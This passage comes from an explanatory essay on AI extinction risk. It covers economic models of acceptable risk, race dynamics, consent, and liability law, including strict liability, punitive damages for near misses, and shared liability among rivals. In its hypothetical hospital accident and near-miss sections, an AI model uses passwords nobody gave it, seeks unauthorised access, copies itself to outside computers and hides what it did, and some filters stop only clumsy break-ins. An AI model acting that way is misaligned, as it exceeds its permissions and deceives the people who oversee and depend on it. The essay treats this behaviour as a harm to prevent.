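where p is the risk of death and the loss is the value that the person places on staying alive. At a limit of 5%, the gain is worth one-nineteenth of the loss. At 1%, it is worth one ninety-ninth. The executive's gain is therefore about five times as large as everyone else's.

No legal penalty would be worse for the executive than extinction, but the law can reduce the reward. Taking away about 80% of the executive's gain would lower the executive's limit on acceptable extinction risk to 1%. Sharing the benefits more widely would also help, by bringing the public's limit closer to the executive's.

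The executive can also be more cautious than other people. A patient who expects to die within a year might accept a 30% risk for a good chance of a cure. If the system carried a 10% risk, the patient would want to go ahead and the executive would refuse. Someone living in extreme poverty might accept a larger risk than a healthy millionaire. Shared exposure therefore leads developers to take more risk than some people would accept and less than others would want.

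### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says that he made up the 1%. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

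growth rate > yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000, or about six times as much. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

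How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If every doubling of income is equally welcome, it takes 40 years, by which time incomes are 55 times higher and humanity has taken a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a total risk of 4%. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't start under either assumption.

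Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble. When society adopts it, either everyone dies immediately or everyone survives and keeps the benefits. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking in this model.

| What another doubling of income is worth | 10% growth | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth, and life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
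| Almost as much as the last one | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because extra money soon does little more for people. Longer life justifies a much larger risk. According to Jones, extra years of life and a risk of death are "in the same units", so the benefit of longer life doesn't shrink as people get richer.

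The first model also shows how rich and poor people would disagree. Suppose that each doubling of income is worth half as much as the last and that everyone's income would grow at the same rate. A person who consumes twice the American average already values a year of life at 13 times a year's consumption, and would refuse to start. A person who consumes half the average would continue for about 11 years and accept a total risk of 11%.

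An AI executive is far richer than either of them, and so should be the most cautious. If developers wanted only money, their exposure to extinction might make them even more careful than the objection supposes. The executive's 5% limit makes more sense if the reward is something a rich person can't already buy.

### Bostrom's model of longer lives

One such reward is a much longer life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. People that age die so rarely that, if their risk never rose, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Launching superintelligence at once, rather than never, increases that person's expected remaining life if

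(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the risk that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without it, and he thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is misleading. Just as the patient may still want to wait for a better surgeon, society may want to wait while researchers make the system safer. People will die in the meantime, so the best delay depends on how long they would otherwise live. The next table applies Bostrom's basic formula to three people, assuming the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year.

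| Years the person can expect to live without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if the alternative is never | Best time to wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 99% | None |
| 40 | 97% | About 8 months |
| 75 | 95% | About 6 years |

A middle-aged executive, a child and an old person would all die in the same disaster, but the best launch date differs for each. An executive who chose the best date for someone with 40 years left would launch more than five years too early for the child, while the old person would find even an eight-month wait too long. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch.

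The basic formula overstates people's willingness to take risks. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he gives less value to each additional year of life, the best delays become longer, though rarely very long. In several versions of the model, developers should move quickly until the system is ready and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers can test the actual system at that point.

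Bostrom's calculation covers only people who are alive now. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that this isn't the moral view he would endorse all things considered. A person's age evidently doesn't settle whether they want an early launch. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's calculation he should want an earlier launch than most people do, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for speed abhorrent.

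### Humanity's death and one's own

Bostrom's 97% limit depends on treating extinction as a large number of individual deaths. He notes that the risk in the formula could also stand for the fraction of people who die. By the same arithmetic, a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would then be acceptable, as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones points out that many people feel these are different, and that their view would justify accepting less risk.

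Taleb agrees with those people. *Po nan Jwèt la*, a review of *Skin in the Game*, describes a diagram in which Taleb ranks what a person might put at risk. From bottom to top, they are the individual, family and friends, the tribe, a wider tribe, humanity and the ecosystem. The reviewer denies that the ecosystem is unique or irreplaceable. *Ruin is forever (revisited)* (2018) quotes Taleb's reason for putting the individual so low: "I have a finite shelf life; humanity should have an infinite duration."

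Taleb's ranking of losses is a good argument against the claim that developers already have enough at stake. Developers will die anyway, so in an extinction each would lose the rest of one lifetime, while humanity could lose thousands of generations. A developer who fears extinction only as a personal death is exposed to the smallest loss on Taleb's list while risking one near the top.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, shows how large the difference can be. In this model, society faces some danger every year without superintelligence, and launching it would end that danger but might kill everyone. Waiting makes the launch safer. The best moment comes when the remaining risk of the launch has fallen to

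yearly danger without it ÷ (yearly danger without it + yearly rate of safety progress)

Suppose safety work reduces the launch risk by about 10% a year, and humanity otherwise has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1%. A developer who cares only about staying alive might have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to Bostrom's 40 years. If a successful launch would remove that danger, the developer should launch once the launch risk falls to about 20%.

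Binder concludes that safety research can increase the danger if the people who decide whether to launch care mainly about their own survival. For example, if researchers publish a technique that cuts the launch risk from 30% to 15%, a self-interested developer who would have waited may now go ahead, although humanity would be better off waiting until the risk is 1%.

Taleb's view goes further than Binder's model. *Nassim Nicholas Taleb looks at the risks threatening humanity* (2016) reproduces a passage arguing that destroying everything is much more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth. In the passage, the harm becomes infinite as destruction approaches 100%, so cost-benefit analysis no longer makes sense. This goes too far, because almost anything could have some tiny chance of ending humanity. Häggström gives the example of crossing a street, which could set off a chain of events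 as unlikely as the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo that led to the First World War. If we treated the harm of extinction as infinite, we could justify neither crossing the street nor staying at home. Taleb's argument requires only that humanity's death be far worse than one's own.

### If rivals will build it anyway

A leader who expects a rival to release an equally dangerous system next month may think that holding back won't save anyone and will only affect who gets the rewards if people survive. Fear of death would then give that leader no reason to stop.

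More often, an additional developer would add some risk. Suppose five developers each have a system with a separate 3% chance of killing everyone. Each is run by an executive who would accept a risk of up to 5%. Every executive compares the extra 3% with the reward and goes ahead. Together they create a risk of about 14%, which all five would have refused. They would all be better off with a rule that stopped everyone, but none of them gains by stopping alone.

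Elon Musk has described this reasoning openly. He founded an AI company after warning that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In remarks from June 2025 that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, he said that AI was coming whether or not he took part, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. He thought the result would most likely be good, but said that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

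Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think this explanation contains some truth but is overused. They say that researchers now often defend their work by arguing that China would otherwise get there first, but that OpenAI's founders didn't say this at the start. They think people who really expected disaster from either side would at least propose a treaty.

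By 2026 many insiders were asking for regulation or a global pause. Axios found the companies practically begging for one or the other while going ahead at full speed. People who were afraid to die but unable to stop alone would behave this way, but so would a company that wanted to look responsible and expected governments to do nothing. The requests are therefore only moderate evidence of fear.

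Developers can also rely too heavily on the belief that rivals will build the technology anyway. If the closest rival is three months behind, the leader can give everyone three more months by holding back. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system is ready, so a short pause then could be valuable. A pause by the leader also needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when somebody catches up. However, leads were small when Bostrom wrote, and it was unclear who was ahead.

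### Glory and moral views

Bostrom's list of personal reasons for wanting AI sooner includes "glory, profit, influence". The desire for glory is hard to deter with exposure to extinction, because glory may be worth the most to people who already have everything else. Whoever builds the first superintelligence might expect to be remembered for thousands of years, and expect the company that comes second to be forgotten. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun described a wide variety of motives among the people building frontier AI, including sincere optimism about what it will do for humanity.

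Some people might not regard extinction as a complete loss. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that many people in AI companies lean toward utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. If AI systems could enjoy life more than humans do, a strict utilitarian might prefer a universe full of happy AIs to one with humans in charge. Hendrycks describes another group, which he calls accelerationists, who see more intelligent machines as humanity's natural heirs. He cites estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals would accept extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive.

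These figures are one researcher's guesses and don't show what company heads think. The best-known defender of such views is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the methods used to train AI, who has said it would be OK if humans died out because they were holding the universe back. But Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* points out that Sutton doesn't make decisions at a big technology firm. Hendrycks also grants that perhaps none of the influential utilitarians would endorse extinction. The worry is that some of them would accept a higher risk of extinction to give AIs a better future.

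Utilitarianism can also make people much more careful. Häggström repeats Bostrom's calculation that 10 million billion people could still be born on Earth. If they all count, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. A utilitarian who doubts that AIs can feel anything therefore has a very strong reason to prevent extinction, while one who is sure that they can may have a much weaker one. The risk of dying affects both in the same way, so it can't correct this difference.

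### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose the true risk of extinction is 10%, and the executives of five AI developers would all stop if they knew this. Each has a one-in-five chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to go ahead. The chance of a launch is then 20% with one developer and 67% with five whose mistakes are independent. Real developers read much of the same research and may make the same mistakes, so the increase would be smaller. But a launch by any one of them would endanger everyone, including the developers who judged the risk correctly.

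Trout's point about optimistic founders fits what Yudkowsky and Soares remember of 2015, when some people already expected superintelligence to be very hard to align, but none of those people founded OpenAI. Optimism can't be the whole explanation, though, because several leaders have given alarming estimates of the risk. Shane Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind, once put the risk of extinction within a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

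Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many developers believe in the danger without feeling it. They compare AI companies with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a one-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years and would be horrified by a 10% chance of killing anyone. A person can argue sincerely that AI may end the world and still never picture their own children dying. If this guess is right, the risk of extinction deters developers much less than the size of the loss suggests, because people guard against the losses they can imagine.

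Filtering can't help either, because extinction would remove reckless developers and their victims together and leave nobody to learn from it. By contrast, after the Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded, his apprentice developed better safety precautions.

A developer who sets a firm limit on extinction risk can still take too much risk by applying the limit to each model separately, because repeated risks accumulate, as Taleb and Sandis argue. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a risk of up to 2% that continued AI development causes extinction. Häggström warns that if every new model carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after a few dozen releases.

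### Consent

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Because the driver would die too, the passengers can be fairly sure the offer is sincere. They are still entitled to refuse, and a driver who jumped without asking would wrong them even if the car landed safely.

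The same is true of a neighbor who does dangerous chemistry at home. In Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, a man named Tom says his experiments could kill everyone in the apartment complex. The other residents should call the police even if they doubt him. Knowing that Tom lives there too wouldn't reassure them.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient hears the odds and decides whether to have the operation, but a developer that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on eight billion people at once, including children and healthy adults who would rather wait.

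Asking everyone for consent isn't practical. If everyone had a veto, a single refusal would stop the project, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technology that made people richer. But if people can't opt out, it is hard to call this informed consent. Häggström takes this dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and concludes that society should decide collectively, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but he saw nothing like this in 2025.

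People who want superintelligence soon can reply that nobody asked them about waiting either. About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them would gladly have taken the risk. A vote to wait would impose a loss on them, and either choice forces one side's preference on the other. But most people would survive a delay and could vote again later, whereas extinction is permanent. That is a good reason to require agreement before a launch rather than before a delay, at least while waiting still makes the launch safer.

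## Strict liability and punitive damages

Under tort law, courts decide who pays for harm after it happens, whereas a vote would settle in advance which risks a developer may impose on other people. Tort law makes developers careful only if they expect to lose in court, and in the United States they often have good reason to think they would win.

### What victims have to prove

Most injury claims depend on negligence. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, everyone, including AI developers, owes a duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. The victim has to prove that the developer breached this duty and that the breach caused the injury. Courts look closely at industry practice, so a developer that runs the same tests as its competitors is much safer from lawsuits than one that skips a test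 they all run, even if those tests are poor.

In the imagined hospital accident, the patients' lawyers would have to name something the developer should have done differently, such as training the model not to use passwords that nobody gave it. They couldn't argue that the developer should have kept the model off the market. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts don't count withholding a model as a reasonable precaution.

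Product liability is based on the product rather than the company's conduct. The victim must typically show that a safer design was available or that the maker should have warned of a danger. Lawyers often call this strict liability, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict liability and negligence. Asking whether a safer design was reasonable comes close to asking whether the company took reasonable care.

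Strict liability may not cover AI at all. In 2024, courts mostly didn't treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical one. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that judges are beginning to change their minds. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product claim against a chatbot's maker go forward.

Claims can also fail for reasons unrelated to how careful the developer was. The victim has to connect the harm to a particular system, and someone whose bank password was stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved.

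Developers can also blame the user. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, the company responded that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. If a user harms somebody else, courts usually ask whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse. Developers' own warnings make it hard for them to deny that they could. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because the judges thought such liability would be bad for society. Courts could do the same for AI developers.

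American courts also generally refuse to award damages in negligence for financial losses that don't involve an injury or damaged property. This rule would apply to the ambulance service that paid its crews overtime.

Finally, a contract can limit what a customer recovers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. A patient who never signed the contract keeps their rights, but the contract can require the software firm to reimburse the developer for whatever the patient wins.

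| Loss in the hospital accident | Amount | What stands in the way today | Would strict liability help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients' deaths and injuries | $100 million | Finding something the developer did wrong; for some patients, proving what the delay did | Yes, but not with proving what the delay did |
| The twelve hospitals' lost income and repairs | $250 million | Their contracts; the rule on purely financial loss | Mostly not |
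| Losses to neighboring hospitals, ambulance services and the state | $50 million | The rule on purely financial loss | No |

Strict liability alone would therefore help with about a quarter of the harm. To make developers bear the rest, a legislature would also have to change the rule on financial losses.

How much the patients collect also depends on where they sue. Suppose a court awards them $100 million and finds the software firm 40% responsible. Weil explains in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview by Daniel Filan, that in most states they could collect the full amount from the developer, which would then have to recover $40 million from a firm that may not have it. In other states the developer would owe only $60 million, and the patients would have to seek the rest from the firm.

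### Precautions and releases that courts can't judge

The law on abnormally dangerous activities imposes strict liability on people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a neighbor whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. The neighbor has to pay, however good the cage was. Weil thinks courts could also apply strict liability to training and releasing AI systems that nobody can reliably predict or control.

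Courts have been reluctant to add to the list, and they tend to stop applying the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object leaves its control. The second limit may matter less for AI, because most customers use frontier models over the internet while the models stay on computers that the developer owns or rents. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download could argue more convincingly that it has given up control.

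The main argument for strict liability is that courts can judge only some of a developer's choices. Suppose a developer could prevent $200 million of expected harm by spending $50 million to invent a better way to detect deception in its models. A court is unlikely to find it negligent for failing to invent something, so the developer would gain nothing from the investment under a negligence rule, whereas under strict liability it would save $200 million in expected damages.

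Negligence liability also has little effect on the decision to release a model. In the next example, a developer has taken every precaution a court would require and must decide whether to release either of two models, both of which would still do some harm.

| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's profit | $300 million | $300 million |
| Users' benefit, beyond what they pay | $100 million | $400 million |
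| Expected harm to other people | $500 million | $500 million |
| Total | −$100 million | +$200 million |
| Released under negligence? | Yes | Yes |
| Released under strict liability? | No | Only if the developer can charge more |

Under negligence, the developer releases both models because it pays for none of the harm, even though Model X leaves society worse off. Strict liability keeps the developer from releasing Model X.

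Weil argues more broadly that liability works even when the government doesn't know how to make AI safe. A regulator has to decide which precautions to require, while strict liability leaves developers, who have most of the experts, to work that out themselves. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one, because lawsuits can take years or even decades, most settle before a court has clarified the law, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers don't pay for the risks they create.

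The two sides disagree less than that title suggests, since both would keep lawsuits alongside regulation. Weil wants any new safety law to state that it doesn't replace lawsuits. Weil's argument is better for dangers that only the developer understands, but the opposing argument is better when the harm could be too large to pay for.

When a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes, a negligence rule gives it more reason to take a well-known precaution than strict liability does, as Shavell showed. A legislature could get some of the effect of each rule by making developers strictly liable and adding a penalty when they are careless.

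### Lost innovation and misuse by others

Strict liability can keep a worthwhile model off the market. Model Y's developer would earn $300 million and owe $500 million, so it doesn't release the model, even though doing so would leave people $200 million better off in total. Senator Cynthia Lummis made a similar argument for a bill that would protect developers when trained professionals use their tools, unless the developers act recklessly. Her office told NBC News that outdated liability rules "discourage innovation".

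The developer could also charge more. Users of Model Y get $400 million more in value than they pay, so they would still buy it if the developer raised its prices by $250 million in total, which would make it profitable to release. Users of Model X wouldn't pay enough to make it profitable. If developers can raise their prices this way, strict liability leads to the right decision about both models. The innovation argument is strongest when they can't, for instance because most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers, or because a foreign competitor that American courts can't reach sells something similar for less.

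Liability for other people's crimes is harder to defend. A developer that had to pay for every fraud committed with its model would be like a phone company that had to pay for every fraudulent call. The developer could reduce fraud only by watching its customers more closely or refusing many honest ones.

Two proposals avoid this by applying strict liability only to certain harms. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, suggests that Congress consider strict liability for malicious use of models that have been stolen or released for anyone to download, since nobody can withdraw such a model afterward. The Future of Life Institute has written a model state law that would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm from frontier models. Under that law, a developer might be liable for harm from a biological weapon but would face no added liability for ordinary fraud.

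Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, objects to relying on lawsuits. He argues that judges and juries in fifty states would in effect make AI policy one case at a time, after the harm was done, and that developers would be sued over damage their customers had caused. His 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers' safety practices. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that met the standard would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse.

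Ball's worry about unpredictable juries applies more to negligence than to strict liability, because under strict liability juries don't have to decide what was reasonable. The objection about misuse, however, applies more to strict liability. Certification would give developers clearer rules, but it has the weakness Weil sees in regulation. The certifiers would have to know what makes a model safe, and a certified developer would have less reason to take precautions the certifiers hadn't thought of.

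### Damages for a disaster that didn't happen

None of this helps with losses that nobody can pay for or survive. Weil's law review article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes making developers pay for the risk of such losses in near-miss cases. The court would compensate the victims of the smaller accident and add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took.

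Suppose that extinction would cost L and that releasing a certain model has a probability p of causing it. The developer ought to treat p × L as one of its costs. The courts can collect it only in near misses. If the release has a probability q of leading to a near miss that ends in a lawsuit, and the court then awards D, the developer expects to pay q × D. This equals the expected cost of extinction when

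D = p × L / q

American agencies value a life at about $10 million. For 8 billion people, L is $80 quadrillion, leaving aside everyone who might have been born later. If p is one in a million, p × L is $80 billion. The award then has to be $800 billion if the chance of a near miss is 10%, and $80 trillion, more than half of the world's annual output, if the chance is 0.1%.

The next table shows what a developer with $210 billion, like Anthropic after its public offering, would expect to pay in punitive damages.

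| Chance of a near miss (q) | Award needed | Most the developer could pay | Developer's expected payment | Share of the $80 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $160 billion | $160 billion | $80 billion | 100% |
| 10% | $800 billion | $210 billion | $21 billion | 26% |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $210 billion | $2.1 billion | 3% |
| 0.1% | $80 trillion | $210 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.3% |

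An award can change a developer's behavior even if the developer can't pay it in full. If the near miss were the $400 million hospital accident, a 10% chance of having to compensate the victims would cost the developer $40 million on average. The threat of punitive damages would raise that to about $21 billion, roughly 500 times as much. This is only a quarter of the right incentive, but it is far more than developers have now.

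The limit on what the developer can pay causes a different problem when the risk is larger, because the award stops rising with the risk. With a 10% chance of a near miss, this developer would lose everything it has if its model carried an extinction risk above about one in four million. It would lose the same amount whether the risk was one in a million or one in a thousand. If insiders such as Hubinger, who puts the overall risk from AI above 10%, are even roughly right, the award would be the same for models with enormously different risks.

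Weil would also charge developers for the risk of disasters short of extinction. In an example from Filan's interview, a model has a one in a million chance of killing everyone and a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the second risk adds $1 billion to the $80 billion for the first. Weil would leave out disasters that insurance can cover, because ordinary damages already deal with them. As Weil understands it, policies currently stop at around $10 billion, enough for about a thousand deaths.

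American law doesn't allow such awards today. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil writes in a summary of the article that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Constitution also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. For the hospital accident, that limits the award to about $3.6 billion, less than half a percent of the $800 billion. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, but it can't change the constitutional limit. Judges would have to agree to compare the award with the harm the developer risked instead of the harm it did.

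### How a court could estimate the risk

A jury would have to estimate p. Weil wants it to consider the risk of the particular system, given what the developer knew or should have known at release, rather than the overall chance that AI will destroy humanity. The accident itself is evidence, since a developer whose model copied itself to outside computers and hid what it had done had probably missed warning signs. But the jury shouldn't conclude too much from a single failure that nobody expected.

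Experts for the two sides would disagree far more than in ordinary cases. Suppose the victims' expert puts the risk at one in 10,000 and the developer's expert puts it at one in a billion. With a 10% chance of a near miss, the award would be $80 trillion by the first estimate and $800 million by the second. A jury could combine the two probabilities by taking their arithmetic mean or their geometric mean, and neither method is obviously wrong. The arithmetic mean would give an award of $40 trillion, and the geometric mean would give about $250 billion.

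Weil isn't very worried about inconsistent jury awards, because developers respond to the average award they expect, so errors in both directions should cancel out. This is true only if the developer can pay the high awards. If it can't, it pays only what it owns, and the high awards don't fully offset the low ones. Suppose the right award is $200 billion, and half of all juries would award $20 billion and the other half $380 billion. A developer with $210 billion would pay either $20 billion or $210 billion, an average of $115 billion.

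A fixed formula would leave less to the jury. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a checklist of danger signs, such as the system improving itself, with damages multiplied for each sign present in the accident. Weil told Filan that many of these signs are matters of degree, so juries would keep a lot of discretion, and that the formula would track the real risk only loosely. A legislature could write a better formula into law, but Weil doesn't think anyone knows enough to write one yet.

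A tax on dangerous AI models at release would be harder to design than a carbon tax, which Weil used to advocate. He likes such taxes in general, but every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, while two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A tax on size would therefore charge careful and careless developers alike, whereas courts deciding liability would at least have an accident to examine.

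Developers' lawyers might also advise them not to estimate a model's extinction risk, because an internal memo putting it at one in 10,000 would be worth trillions of dollars to plaintiffs. A law based on Weil's idea would need to prevent this, perhaps by requiring juries to assume the worst when a developer has made no serious attempt to measure the risk.

### Suppressed near misses

A developer can reduce its expected payment by making its models safer, or by making near misses rarer without doing anything about the larger danger. Suppose again that the chance of a near miss is 10%, the extinction risk is one in a million, and juries award $800 billion, which in this example the developer can pay. It has two options:

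- Retrain the model so that it stops seeking access that nobody gave it. This halves both risks.
- Add a filter that catches clumsy break-ins. This halves the chance of a near miss, but a more capable attempt would get through, so the extinction risk stays the same.

Either option cuts the developer's expected payment from $80 billion to $40 billion, so the developer will choose the cheaper one, which is probably the filter.

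In principle, the formula corrects for this. With the filter in place, q is 5%, so the right award is $1.6 trillion and the developer still expects to pay $80 billion. But this works only if the jury knows what the filter did and the developer has $1.6 trillion. A developer with $210 billion would halve its expected payment by using the filter, even if the jury knew what the filter did.

Weil acknowledged the problem when a reader raised it in the online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The solution proposed there is to award punitive damages only if the cheapest way to prevent the near miss would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. A developer that could have prevented an accident only with a filter wouldn't owe punitive damages for that accident, so it would have less reason to build the filter instead of retraining the model. Weil concedes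 that the proposal wouldn't work well if developers expect few near misses before a catastrophe. In the table, the developer's expected payment likewise falls almost to zero as q gets smaller.

Hiding an accident is cheaper than preventing it. The government can respond by rewarding disclosure. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes how a White House task force urged agencies in November 2026 to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. The recommendation covers penalties from regulators, not lawsuits by victims. Courts could also reduce punitive damages for accidents that a developer reports promptly, but they would then have to increase them for accidents it hid, or developers would pay too little on average.

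### Making rivals pay

A company's assets limit how much it can pay in both compensation and Weil's punitive damages. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. Friedman bases this on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails and charge the surviving insurers.

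A formula would set each rival's share according to how risky that rival is, and might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose a developer with $210 billion causes $2 trillion of harm. Its rivals owe the remaining $1.79 trillion, and one with a 40% share owes $716 billion. If the chance of this disaster is 1%, that rival's expected loss from its competitor's model is about $7 billion.

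The developer that might cause the disaster is no more careful than before, and would still skip a $5 billion precaution that halves the 1% chance of disaster. But that precaution would save its rivals almost $9 billion in total, so they could pay for it themselves and still save money.

Friedman expects this to make developers monitor one another. They might agree on safety standards and outside audits. They would also have a reason to share methods for controlling AI systems freely, because a competitor's accident would cost them money too. They might also insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and offer more cover to members that took more precautions. The nuclear companies inspected one another for a similar purpose, although they feared a backlash after an accident rather than having to help pay for it.

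The arrangement depends on cooperation among rivals. The precaution saves the rival with the 40% share about $3.6 billion, which is less than it costs, so no single rival would pay for it. Each would also prefer that the others do the monitoring. Developers guard their methods closely, so it is hard for a competitor to find out what they are neglecting.

Cooperation between competitors can turn into collusion. It can be hard to tell whether developers agreed to postpone a release until it is safer or because the old model still sells well. Friedman thinks antitrust law probably already allows genuine safety agreements, but favors adding an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. The exemption would need narrow wording and somebody to enforce its limits. Otherwise, established developers could agree on standards that no newcomer can afford, and plausibly defend them on the grounds that they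 might have to pay for any newcomer's accidents.

The formula for dividing the bill is another weakness. Computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a developer is, not how careful. A large company with excellent safeguards would owe more than a small reckless one, and shrinking would reduce its share more easily than improving its safeguards would. Friedman compares the formula to the one that American deposit insurance uses to charge banks, but bank regulators have seen thousands of banks fail and know much more about what makes a bank risky.

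Making rivals share the bill can also create moral hazard if they start paying too early. Friedman's simplest answer is that they pay nothing until the responsible developer has used up all its assets. That could destroy a company that is close to an important safety discovery, or leave its staff and technology to a less scrupulous buyer. Friedman therefore also considers a fixed trigger for rivals' payments, which the developer would have to repay as loans. Friedman argues that any remaining moral hazard would at least give rivals another reason to watch one another, whereas today the public bears the cost.

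A legislature could combine this idea with Weil's. If rivals had to cover punitive damages too, an industry with a combined $2 trillion could pay the full award for a one in a million risk as long as the chance of a near miss was at least 4%. For one developer with $210 billion, the chance would have to be at least 38%. But as Friedman says, rivals would owe nothing unless courts held the first developer liable.

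### European law

A new European Union Product Liability Directive will make it easier to hold AI developers liable. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defect causes death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm) or damage to property, the manufacturer is liable whether or not it was careful. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, once each member state has put it into national law. According to Axios, it is likely to make it easier to get compensation for defective commercial AI software.

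Victims will still have to prove that the product was defective, but courts will be able to order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, courts will also be able to presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim has shown that this is likely.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. If the hospital accident happened in Germany, injured patients could claim, but the hospitals and the ambulance service couldn't. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states have some freedom to remove this defense. AI developers may rely on it often, since nobody fully understands how their models work.

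The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. It would have helped victims get evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product directive, such as the hospitals', therefore still depend on national laws, which differ from country to country.

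### American lawsuits and bills

By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general had also asked the company to preserve documents about a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The lawsuits could settle whether a chatbot is a product and how far a company can blame its users. Most of them concern people who used ChatGPT themselves, so they may offer little guidance on cases where an AI agent harms strangers.

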